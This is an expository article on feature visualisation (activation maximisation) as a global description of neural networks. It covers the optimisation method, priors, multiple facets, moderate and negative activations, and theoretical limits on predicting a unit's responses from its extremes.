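# The limits of feature visualisation as a global description of a neural network

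## How feature visualisation works and why it needs no input

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is a method for studying trained neural networks. It uses numerical optimisation to construct an input, usually an image, that makes one chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible. People then look at the image and judge what that part detects. Researchers have applied the method mostly to image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and return a label such as "zebra" or "volcano". The procedure usually starts from random noise, not a photograph, so its results seem to describe the network itself rather than how it handles a particular case. This makes the method a candidate for a global description of a network, one that holds for any input. Whether a collection of such images can provide that description depends largely on the details of the procedure.

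### Inside an image classifier

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. The network in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) takes pictures 227 pixels wide and 227 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers in total. These pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, using weights set by training, and applies a simple non-linear function. AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that this network closely copies, has about 60 million parameters.

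The smallest component is a neuron, which produces one number, its activation, for a given picture. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of its input. Each filter's activations form a sheet, called a channel. The fifth convolutional layer of this network has 256 channels of 13 × 13 neurons, or 43,264 neurons. Channel 151 responded to human faces in front of a webcam, a cat's face and photographs of lions, although ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs used for training, has no "face" label. Adding up or averaging the activations in a channel gives a single activation for the whole channel. "Unit" below means either a neuron or a channel summarised this way.

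The last layer has one neuron per label. Each neuron's activation is a class logit, a raw score for how strongly the picture supports that label. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

### Local and global explanation

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented both kinds of explanation. For a local explanation, they took one photograph and one class, and computed how much a slight change to each pixel would change the class score. Plotting the size of that derivative at every pixel gives a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change affects the score most. The map requires a single backward pass through the network and applies only to that photograph, so another photograph of the same breed of dog gives a different map.

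Their other technique generates an image for a class without starting from a photograph. It begins with a blank image and repeatedly adjusts it using the same derivative as a saliency map, until the image scores highly for the class. The result, in their words, "is not specific to any particular image". A saliency map, by contrast, evaluates the derivative only once, at a given picture.

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) defines global explanation as the study of a model's general behaviour through the role of its components, "detached from single datapoints". *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) distinguishes explanations of an entire model from explanations of individual neurons, and counts both as global. Feature visualisation is global in the neuron-level sense. It isn't tied to any input, but it describes one component at a time, and a collection of these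 descriptions does not yet describe the whole model.

Some writers call this kind of work introspection, by which they mean people inspecting a model's insides rather than a model reporting on itself.

### The optimisation

The usual objective is

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where x is an image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image acquires some unwanted property. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and "argmax" means the image for which the bracket is largest. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of squared pixel values as R, which discourages extreme pixels.

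No formula gives x* for a deep network, so the method climbs towards it:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network forward on the image and read off the target's activation.
3. Run backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, to get the gradient. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which a tiny increase would raise or lower the activation.
4. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image, and subtract a small multiple of the penalty's gradient.
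5. Return to step 2 with the new image. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when the activation reaches a chosen level.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write one round as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R/∂xₜ

with ε₁ and ε₂ as step sizes. They point out that this is close to ordinary training with the roles exchanged. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images, whereas here the weights stay frozen and the image changes. The surface that the procedure climbs generally has many peaks, and nothing guarantees that it ends on the highest.

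In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) produced images for every channel of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable separately, at a learning rate of 0.05. They optimised the image's Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves of different frequencies that add up to the picture, rather than its pixels, and scaled them so that all frequencies carried equal energy. They also changed the colour coordinates to remove the correlation between colour values. Optimising in ordinary pixel coordinates tends to fill the image with fine-grained noise, and these changes reduce it.

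At every step they also disturbed the image before computing the gradient. They padded it by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to five degrees either way, shifted it again by up to eight pixels and cropped off the padding. These changes penalise patterns that excite the unit only at one exact alignment. In their recipe, most of the regularisation that the formula represents as R comes from the coordinates and the disturbances, which also affect how the picture looks.

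### Choosing the target

The letter a in the objective can stand for one neuron at one position or for a whole channel. With a single neuron, only the patch of the image that feeds it affects its activation, so the pattern forms there. With a channel, the objective sums the activations over all positions, so the gradient encourages the same pattern throughout the image. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* also gives a practical reason to use channels, which is that networks often contain millions of neurons, while GoogLeNet has somewhat over 5,000 channels, though that is still a lot of images to look at.

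For a whole layer, the target is the sum of the squares of all its activations. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so each neuron influences the image in proportion to its existing activation, and features that are faintly present get stronger. This method is DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made famous in *Inceptionism* by starting from photographs. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird looked more like one after every pass, and horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas. These results depend on the input photograph as well as the network. *Inceptionism* also includes images started from random noise, and describes only those as "purely the result of the neural network".

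Feature visualisation for an output class can maximise either the class's logit or its probability. If a classifier has three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 1, the first class has a probability of about 58%. Lowering the other two logits to −3 raises that probability to about 99%, although the first class's own logit has not changed. An optimiser that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit for this reason, and reported that images made from the probability were less clear. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits but were less sure why, and they suggest that the softmax may be harder to optimise through.

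Maximising the logit also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image made to maximise "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" neuron as well, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image contains what drives the hartebeest neuron but may not show what distinguishes it from the impala neuron. They prefer to maximise the softmax, or its logarithm, when the aim is a picture specific to one unit. Both choices are valid, but they optimise for different things, so interpreting the picture requires knowing which one was used.

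The same loop works beyond convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran it for 1,000 steps, again with Fourier coefficients and random disturbances, on three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters. In the transformer, they replaced the channel with one hidden dimension, aggregated over all patches. The target can also be a group of neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of the neurons that contributed to a prediction.

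### From 2009 to 2017

Neuroscientists had the idea of a preferred stimulus long before feature visualisation. In the 1950s, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. They had to search among images they already had, whereas a researcher studying an artificial network can build the stimulus by computing the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to the image.

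Erhan, Bengio and colleagues stated the problem in that form in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They worked with two early kinds of deep network, deep belief networks and stacked denoising auto-encoders, on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels). Instead of using a penalty, they rescaled the image after every step to keep its norm (the overall magnitude of its pixel values) fixed. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced digit-like shapes, while units in the image-patch networks produced gratings and corners.

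In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to large ImageNet classifiers, the first to do so as far as they knew. Unconstrained optimisation often produced patterns that no person could recognise. Over the following years researchers worked mainly on this problem, and the objective in 2017 was still nearly the same as in 2009. Yosinski and colleagues combined four constraints on the image, including a periodic blur, and released their software. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) replaced free pixels with the output of a second network that had learned to generate realistic pictures. In 2017 Olah and colleagues remarked that a new approach to such constraints was a main point of most notable papers on the subject.

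### In what sense the result needs no input

A unit in the first layer shows the matter exactly. Leaving aside a constant, its activation before any non-linear function is a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w·x, where w is the unit's filter. With the squared-pixel penalty, the quantity to maximise is w·x − λ‖x‖². Its gradient is w − 2λx, which is zero when

x* = w / 2λ

The optimal image is the filter itself, rescaled. The objective has only one peak, so optimisation reaches this image from any starting noise. The formula uses no photograph, but it does include the penalty, even in this simplest case.

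Deeper units have no such formula, and the starting noise can affect the resulting image, though the evidence on how much is mixed. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most gave roughly the same pattern. When they moved from 12 × 12 patches to 20 × 20, the optimisation no longer settled on a single answer, and they suspected that the small images had been an easy case. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often converge to similar images, whereas *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image. Both can be true for different units and settings, so a single run is weak evidence. Bykov and colleagues allow for this by making several images for each unit.

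Data also enter indirectly through the weights, which training has fitted to millions of photographs. Researchers also often use summary statistics of a dataset in the procedure. Erhan and colleagues rescaled their images to the average norm of the training examples. Simonyan and colleagues added the training set's mean image to the finished result, and Olah and colleagues measured the correlation between colours in the training set to remove it.

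Feature visualisation therefore needs no input only in the sense that the image does not depend on a chosen example. The image still depends on the weights, the objective, the starting noise and the penalty, which here includes the coordinates and the random disturbances. Bykov and colleagues call such a method data-agnostic. They use "data-aware" for methods that search a collection of real inputs for the ones that activate a unit most strongly.

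Because feature visualisation needs no input, it is useful when the training data are secret. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in CLIP, an OpenAI model whose training images are not public. The optimised image showed *Star Wars* material. ImageNet contains no such pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most strongly suggested a different concept, and anyone relying on them would have mislabelled the unit.

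### Causes and correlates

The main argument for optimising, even when the data are available, is that real photographs contain many things at once. The alternative is to run a large collection of images through the network, keep the few that activate the unit most (usually nine) and see what they have in common. If those images show a bird on a branch, as in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. More photographs may not settle which, because birds and branches often appear together.

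Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates the things that cause an activation from the things that merely accompany those causes. It should do this because it changes a pixel only to the extent that the change would raise the activation or lower the penalty. If a branch makes no difference to a unit's activation, the activation's gradient will not add one to the image, however many branches there were in the training set.

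That is a good argument, but the "cause" in it is a cause of the activation inside this particular network, which need not be a defining property of the object. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. Arms only accompany dumbbells in the world, but in this classifier they had apparently become part of what raised the score, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. The images misrepresented dumbbells, but they were useful because they exposed a fault in what the network had learned.

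Optimisation without constraints produces noise patterns that do cause activation but don't occur in ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but give images with little connection to real use, while strong constraints give realistic images but can let the correlations back in. Searching through real photographs sits at the strongly constrained end. The trade-off remains in recent work. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) criticise dataset search for relying on finite data and optimisation for producing images that stray from anything natural.

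The strong argument for optimised images over dataset examples is that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with those causes. This does not justify using optimised images alone. Olah and colleagues checked their readings of them against real photographs and wrote that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The open problems they listed included how neurons interact, which units are meaningful to study, and how to show every kind of input that excites a single unit.

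## What a unit's maximum says about its other responses

An optimised image shows one input that a unit responds to very strongly. A global description would also have to cover the unit's responses to all other inputs, including ordinary photographs that excite it a little or not at all. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how well someone could predict a unit's activation for a new image if they knew exactly where the unit reaches its maximum and minimum. For most kinds of function, including neural networks in general, this knowledge does not guarantee a better prediction than a guess made without it.

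### Four pieces of information

Geirhos and colleagues scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, so an image made of d numbers is a point in the cube [0,1]^d. They scale activations to the same interval. A unit is then a function f that gives each point of the cube a number between 0 and 1, and feature visualisation is a map from that function to four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

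The image x_max produces the unit's highest activation, f_max, and x_min produces its lowest, f_min. These definitions favour the method, since a real optimiser may stop at a lower peak and researchers often show only the maximum.

Whoever interprets the pictures acts as a decoder, D, which is any rule that uses these four items to predict f(x) for every image x. The theory puts no limits on the rule, so D could be a formula, another network or a person. D's error is the largest difference between the predicted and true activations anywhere in the cube.

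Proposition 1 shows that a decoder can always achieve some success. A decoder that ignores both pictures and predicts the halfway value, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. If activations run from 0 to 1, predicting 0.5 every time gives an error of at most 0.5.

By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee an error below half the range. For any decoder and any function f of a given kind, such as a neural network, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with exactly the same visualisation, for which the decoder's error is at least that large.

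The proof needs only two simple functions of a single input x between 0 and 1. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The other climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so any decoder has to make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5 their true values are 0 and 1, and whatever the decoder predicts there, it misses one of them by at least 0.5. (The flat stretches leave several inputs tied for the minimum or maximum. Tilting them very slightly would break the ties and barely narrow the gap.)

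Theorem 2 concerns a much weaker prediction, only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The same two functions show that this can fail too. For x between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half of all possible inputs, one function is in the lower half of its range and the other is in the upper half, so a decoder that is right about one is wrong about the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then ask how much a person would have to know about f in advance for the visualisation to be enough:

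| Assumption about f | Can we predict f(x) exactly? | Can we predict it approximately? | Can we tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a black box) | No | No | No |
| Neural network | No | No | No |
| Neural network trained to minimise a loss | No | No | No |
| Lipschitz (its slope never exceeds a known L) | No | No | Only for small L |
| Piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping straight pieces) | No | No | No |
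| Monotonic (raising any input never lowers it, or never raises it) | No | No | No |
| Convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
| Affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), several inputs | No | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this table, "No" means that nearly every function in the class has a partner with the same visualisation that the decoder gets wrong. It does not mean that every prediction fails, which would be impossible to prove, because for any f there is a decoder that happens to return f. "Yes" means that one decoder recovers every function in the class for every input, which is a much stronger statement than the absence of such a partner. The convex row is a little milder than the others because convexity rules out some shapes, and the unavoidable error there is a quarter of the range.

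### Two linear units and a smooth one

The affine row is the surprising one, since a weighted sum is about the simplest thing a unit could compute. Two inputs are enough to see the problem. On the square [0,1] × [0,1], take

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g reach their minimum of 0 only at (0,0) and their maximum of 1 only at (1,1). At (1,0), though, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. If x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, a unit that computes f responds almost entirely to the first pixel and a unit that computes g almost entirely to the second, yet the optimised image for each unit has both pixels fully bright.

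This happens because the maximum of a weighted sum over a cube always lies at a corner. A positive weight pushes its pixel to 1 and a negative weight pushes it to 0, so the image records the sign of every weight and nothing about its size. (The proof in the paper uses a different pair, with the minimum at (0,1) and the maximum at (1,0). Its appendix also states that an affine function with its minimum at (0,0) is always recoverable, but f and g are a counterexample.)

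The shape of the allowed region makes all the difference. Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius r centred at the origin instead of a cube, and the unit computes w·x + b. The highest activation is then at the point on the surface in the direction of w, and the lowest is directly opposite. Their values are b + r‖w‖ and b − r‖w‖, so

b = (f_max + f_min)/2 and w = (f_max − f_min) x_max / 2r²

The extremes now determine the unit completely. Geirhos and colleagues make the related point that regularisation could make prediction reliable for affine functions even on the cube. The first-layer unit whose optimal image was its own filter is an example. That image shows the relative sizes of the weights because of the squared-pixel penalty.

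Deeper units aren't linear, so it may be more realistic to assume only that the activation changes slowly as the image changes. Suppose a unit's activation f(x) ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.01 when the image moves a Euclidean distance of 1. (The paper measures distance by the largest change in any single value, but Euclidean distance is easier to picture.) Then f(x) must be in the upper half of its range for every image within a distance of 50 from the one that maximises it.

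A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values, so the diagonal of its cube is √150,528, or about 388. Shifting every value by 0.13 moves the image a distance of about 50, and two images of uniform random noise are typically about 158 apart. So for most of the cube, we can't tell from the maximum and this limit on the slope even whether the unit is mostly on or mostly off.

### Do trained networks behave like the counterexamples?

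One objection is that these are worst-case results. They show that for every decoder, some function misleads it, but they leave open whether training ever produces such a function. A classifier trained on photographs is not an arbitrary function on a cube, and the people who look at its visualisations know a lot about images. Someone who sees feathers in a visualisation can guess that the unit will also respond to feathers of another colour or in another position. The theorems don't rule out that a decoder with this knowledge would do well on every unit that anyone actually trains.

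Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn in training, and that they belong to large families of similar functions. They accept that some of these functions may be much more likely than others, depending on the training data. Working out how likely would require a theory of which functions training produces from realistic data, and they leave this as an open problem.

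The table's row for trained networks also leaves the question open. It covers any network that is the best possible fit to *some* distribution of data, so the proof can use one built for the counterexample. The inputs are spread evenly over the cube, where almost every image is noise, and the labels are random, with the probabilities that the counterexample requires. The theorem therefore shows that knowing only that a network was trained is not enough to make a visualisation reliable. Knowing that it was trained on ImageNet might be enough, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

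People do beat chance when they use visualisations to pick which of two photographs activates a unit more, at least when one activation is extremely high and the other extremely low. Geirhos and colleagues don't think this contradicts their argument, because people's habits of interpretation may suit the units in that network but would mislead them about other functions with the same visualisations. That is right, but it matters in practice only if those other functions occur in real networks. The more lasting problem is that readers can't tell from a visualisation which kind of function they are looking at, so they need other evidence, such as a check against photographs, to be confident in their interpretation.

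An experiment in the paper's appendix tested whether the theory applies to real units. If simpler functions are easier to interpret from their extremes, then units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to understand. The researchers studied 84 units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each unit, they took the 20 ImageNet photographs that excited it most, ran 512 steps of feature visualisation from each one, and measured the angle between successive gradients. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so smaller angles indicate a more linear unit. They compared these angles with scores from an earlier experiment, in which people used each unit's visualisations to tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones.

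Units whose gradients turned less at the very start of the path had better scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). Including more steps weakened the correlation. A second measure, the distance between the whole path and a straight line from its start to its end, had no detectable relation to the scores (0.02, p = 0.86).

This is weak support, and Geirhos and colleagues call it preliminary. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks, and the theorems concern a unit's behaviour far from its maximum, which the second measure comes closer to capturing. The theorems also don't strictly predict the effect, because even a perfectly linear unit with many inputs gets a "no" in the table. They are best read as ruling out a guarantee. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out how often visualisations mislead in practice, as Geirhos and colleagues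 did in a separate experiment on ordinary photographs.

### Several kinds of input for one unit

The best-known problem with describing a unit by a single maximum is that it may have others. Many units respond to several visually different kinds of input, called facets. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in mixed4a, one of GoogLeNet's middle layers. The usual procedure produces an image with two eyes and edges that curve downwards, which looks like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several images for the unit and forced them to differ, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards. The images all showed fur, so the researchers revised their reading of the unit from dog heads to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

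The first image correctly shows that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads, but a person who saw only that image would have predicted no response to a furry flank or the spoon. Unit 9 of mixed5a, a later layer, responds to several kinds of ball, and its facets look even less alike.

To produce such sets of images, Olah and colleagues optimise a batch together and add a diversity term to the objective. For each image they first compute a Gram matrix, G, from the activations of a layer. The entry for channels i and j is

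G_ij = Σ over x,y of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

which is large when the two channels are active at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which channels occur together and discards where they do so. It is a description of texture and style, and it comes from work on copying the style of one picture onto another. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images, a and b, after writing each matrix out as one long vector:

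C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖]

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two images have the same pattern of channels. C is −2 for two identical images and rises towards 0 as their patterns become less similar, provided the activations are never negative. Maximising C together with the activation produces images that excite the unit in different styles.

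The diversity term rewards images for differing from one another, and Olah and colleagues describe two kinds of artefact that can result. The term can add things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, and it can divide the facets unnaturally, for example by failing to cleanly separate footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Because the term rewards difference, even a unit with only one facet would produce a varied batch, so the number of different-looking images is a poor guide to the number of facets. When a unit responds to unrelated things, it is also unclear whether the unit is a sensible thing to interpret at all.

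An earlier method takes the facets from real photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that ordinary optimisation was mixing facets together, with one part of the image growing into a piece of a green pepper while another part turned into a red one. Their method for an output class has five steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network, and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
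2. Compress these activations to 50 numbers per photograph, and then to a position on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar photographs close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Start the usual optimisation from each of these blurry averages, instead of from noise.

Visualisations of the "grocery store" neuron in an AlexNet-style classifier included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Those for "bow tie" included a tie on a white background, one or two people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties. The same procedure works for hidden units when it starts from the thousand validation photographs that activate the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues found several facets at every layer, and more in higher layers.

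The network's top labels for two of the "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second, because many training photographs of grocery stores mostly show fruit. As with the hartebeest and impala neurons, one image can strongly activate the neurons for two classes, so even a complete set of facets would not show when the network chooses a given label.

Multifaceted visualisation also gives up some of the independence from data that made optimisation attractive, because it can only find facets that occur in the collection of photographs. The researcher also sets the number of facets at ten in advance. In 2017 Olah and colleagues judged that this approach had had limited success. As for the theorems, knowing more peaks narrows down the possible functions, but Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and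 still behave very differently close to them. They apply the same argument to the dataset examples that activate a unit most strongly.

### Moderate activations

Each facet is a way of exciting a unit strongly, but most inputs in ordinary use excite it only moderately. A researcher with a collection of photographs can sort them by activation and look at any part of the list. Optimisation has no equivalent, because stopping it at a moderate activation would give only one of the enormous number of images with that activation, and probably an unfinished version of the image that maximises activation.

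O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, built a small example in which a unit's maximum hides an important part of what it responds to. They trained a network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position matched shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The network partly learned this shortcut. The six test images with the highest logit for "square" didn't show this, because they were all large squares with no pattern in their position. The shortcut was visible in six images drawn at random from around the point where the logit crosses zero, three of which were other shapes on the left.

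Accuracy would not have exposed the shortcut either, because at this level of bias the network did slightly better on an unbiased test set than a network trained without the bias.

Six images make an illustration and little more, so the researchers also tried the idea on two standard collections of photographs. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds placed on new backgrounds, and in 95% of the training set the background matches the type of bird. In CelebA the task is to recognise blonde hair, and only 1% of the training photographs show blonde men. For each class O'Mahony and colleagues collected the photographs with a logit close to zero, removed those with doubtful labels, grouped the rest by similarity and looked at the groups. One CelebA group consisted of blonde people with short hair and other features associated with men. They used such groups to retrain the last layer of the network.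 They then measured accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the network handled worst:

| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

The photographs in the middle of the range contained useful information about the shortcut, but it is less clear whether this applies to units in general. O'Mahony and colleagues studied only output neurons and left hidden layers to future work. A classifier tends to be unsure when a logit is near zero, so their method may be better at collecting difficult photographs than at interpreting a unit.

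Methods that label units automatically usually keep only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations and check which labelled objects or textures those activations overlap with in the images. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, instead divide all of a hidden unit's non-zero activations into several ranges. For each range, they search for the logical formula, such as "sky OR blue", whose regions in the images best match the regions where the activation falls in that range. The kind of label changed with the range, and in preliminary experiments the network used several of the ranges in its decisions.

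This doesn't mean that every level of activation has its own meaning. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies the same algorithm and reports that the lowest ranges are often labelled with colours and backgrounds, and that most units share these labels. It describes these activations as unspecialised and less important than the rest. Ignoring the lowest activations may therefore lose little information, but ignoring those in the middle of the range is harder to justify.

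Recent work on language models points to the same middle region. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded how strongly neurons responded to texts on different topics. In the neurons most relevant to a topic, the activations for each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the distributions for different topics often overlapped only a little. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, is mainly associated with science and technology. News items that produced activations near the average of its distribution were about microprocessors. Those near the upper end were partly about business, such as an item on subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end touched on sport and world news. For a neuron like this, the strongest example would be a poor guide to its main topic.

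Haider and colleagues then tested whether activations in these ranges affect the model's behaviour. They assigned each topic the interval from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations for that topic and τ sets the width. Suppressing a neuron only when its activation fell inside the interval still removed the target topic, and it did up to 25 percentage points (14 on Llama) less damage to other topics than switching the neuron off completely. However, the topics' activation distributions overlapped heavily in less relevant neurons and in early layers.

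The pattern is different in sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features commonly have a clear focus at their highest activations and more noise at lower ones. One feature's highest activations were all on text about nuclear weapons, while its lower ones were on text about international conflict more broadly. Another feature responded most strongly to text about the Space Shuttle, but it also responded more weakly to "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and to "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. For such a feature, the maximum identifies the core meaning but makes the feature look more precise than it is.

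### Negative activations

A unit's response can also be negative. This hardly matters in many image classifiers, because a ReLU follows each weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero. A great many images then tie for the minimum, so seeing one of them explains little about the unit. One can still visualise the weighted sum before the ReLU, and Olah and colleagues mention that optimisation can produce a very negative example as well as a very positive one.

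Many language models replace ReLU with smoother functions that let some negative values through. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) argues that researchers still follow a habit from ReLU networks: they define what a neuron represents by the inputs that push it up and treat the negative side as inert. The paper finds more structure on the negative side in models without ReLUs than in models with them, and links that structure to syntax.

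*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron for which relying on the maximum alone would be a serious mistake. This neuron multiplies a gate by an input term, so its activation can be strongly negative when the gate is open and the input term is below zero. Its highest activations, around +2.8, came from computer code with comparison and minus signs and from a text about adding and subtracting. Its lowest, down to −4.5, came from phrases about time, such as "it wasn't until 1817". A search for the maximum would have missed the response to "until", even though it was larger in size than the positive responses.

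### Describing the whole range at once

Zhou and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from problems of this kind. They argue that a feature's meaning lies in how it would reshape the whole distribution of natural images, and that neither the single highest image nor the set above some cut-off captures this. Small changes to a cut-off can replace many of the selected examples and make a feature appear to mean something else. Their alternative gives every image a new weight:

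q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and β sets the strength of the effect. With β = 0, the distribution doesn't change. With β = 1, an image with an activation of 3 gains about 7.4 times as much weight as one with an activation of 1. Very large values of β leave only the images close to the maximum. In a two-dimensional toy example, at the highest activation level tested, a small increase in the target activation moved this distribution about half as far as it moved a distribution with a sharp cut-off.

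Samples from q can show moderately activating images in proportion to how common they are, which a single optimised image can't do. They still favour high activations, so studying negative responses would need a separate run with the sign reversed. The formula requires p, the distribution of natural images, which nobody can write down. Zhou and colleagues replace p with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so the samples depend on what the generator has learned as well as on the feature.

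## How much of the image comes from the method's own assumptions

A prior is an assumption about what images look like, which researchers build into the optimisation. Diffusion models, penalties, random disturbances and the choice of coordinates are all priors. The picture reflects both the unit and the prior, and a stronger prior makes it harder to tell which of them a given detail comes from.

### Why unconstrained optimisation produces noise

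Without a prior, gradient ascent fills the image with fine speckle that strongly activates the unit but looks like nothing in particular. This happens partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a unit's activation changes by only 0.001, on average, for each change of 1 in a single pixel value. Moving all 150,528 values of a colour image by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the activation, then raises it by about 1.5, and a person would hardly notice the difference. Many small changes can therefore add up to a high activation without producing anything that resembles an object.

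Adversarial examples depend on the same sensitivity. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph, and the classifier's label changes although the photograph looks the same. *Feature Visualization* describes adversarial examples and the noise in visualisations as closely related. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) supports the connection by noting that the noise is less common in networks that resist adversarial examples.

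The architecture also affects the pattern of the noise. Many layers move their filters two pixels at a time. If a filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel in a row falls under two positions of the filter and the pixels in between fall under only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every second pixel. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard, which gradient ascent copies into the image. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of activations, have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues think these effects are an important part of the explanation but say that nobody fully understands the noise.

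A prior that removes the noise gives a better idea of how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, but it hides how the unit behaves on other inputs.

### Penalties, disturbances and coordinates

The mildest remedies penalise fine detail directly. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 100 pixels, a single edge between black and white gives a total of 1, while alternating black and white pixels give 99. The penalty therefore removes speckle but keeps large shapes. Fur and wire mesh also alternate quickly, so the picture for a unit that detects them will be smoother than it should be.

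Blurring the image after every step works in much the same way, because it weakens high frequencies more than low ones. It also softens edges, which are often what the unit detects. A bilateral filter avoids some of this softening by smoothing an area without blurring across its edges.

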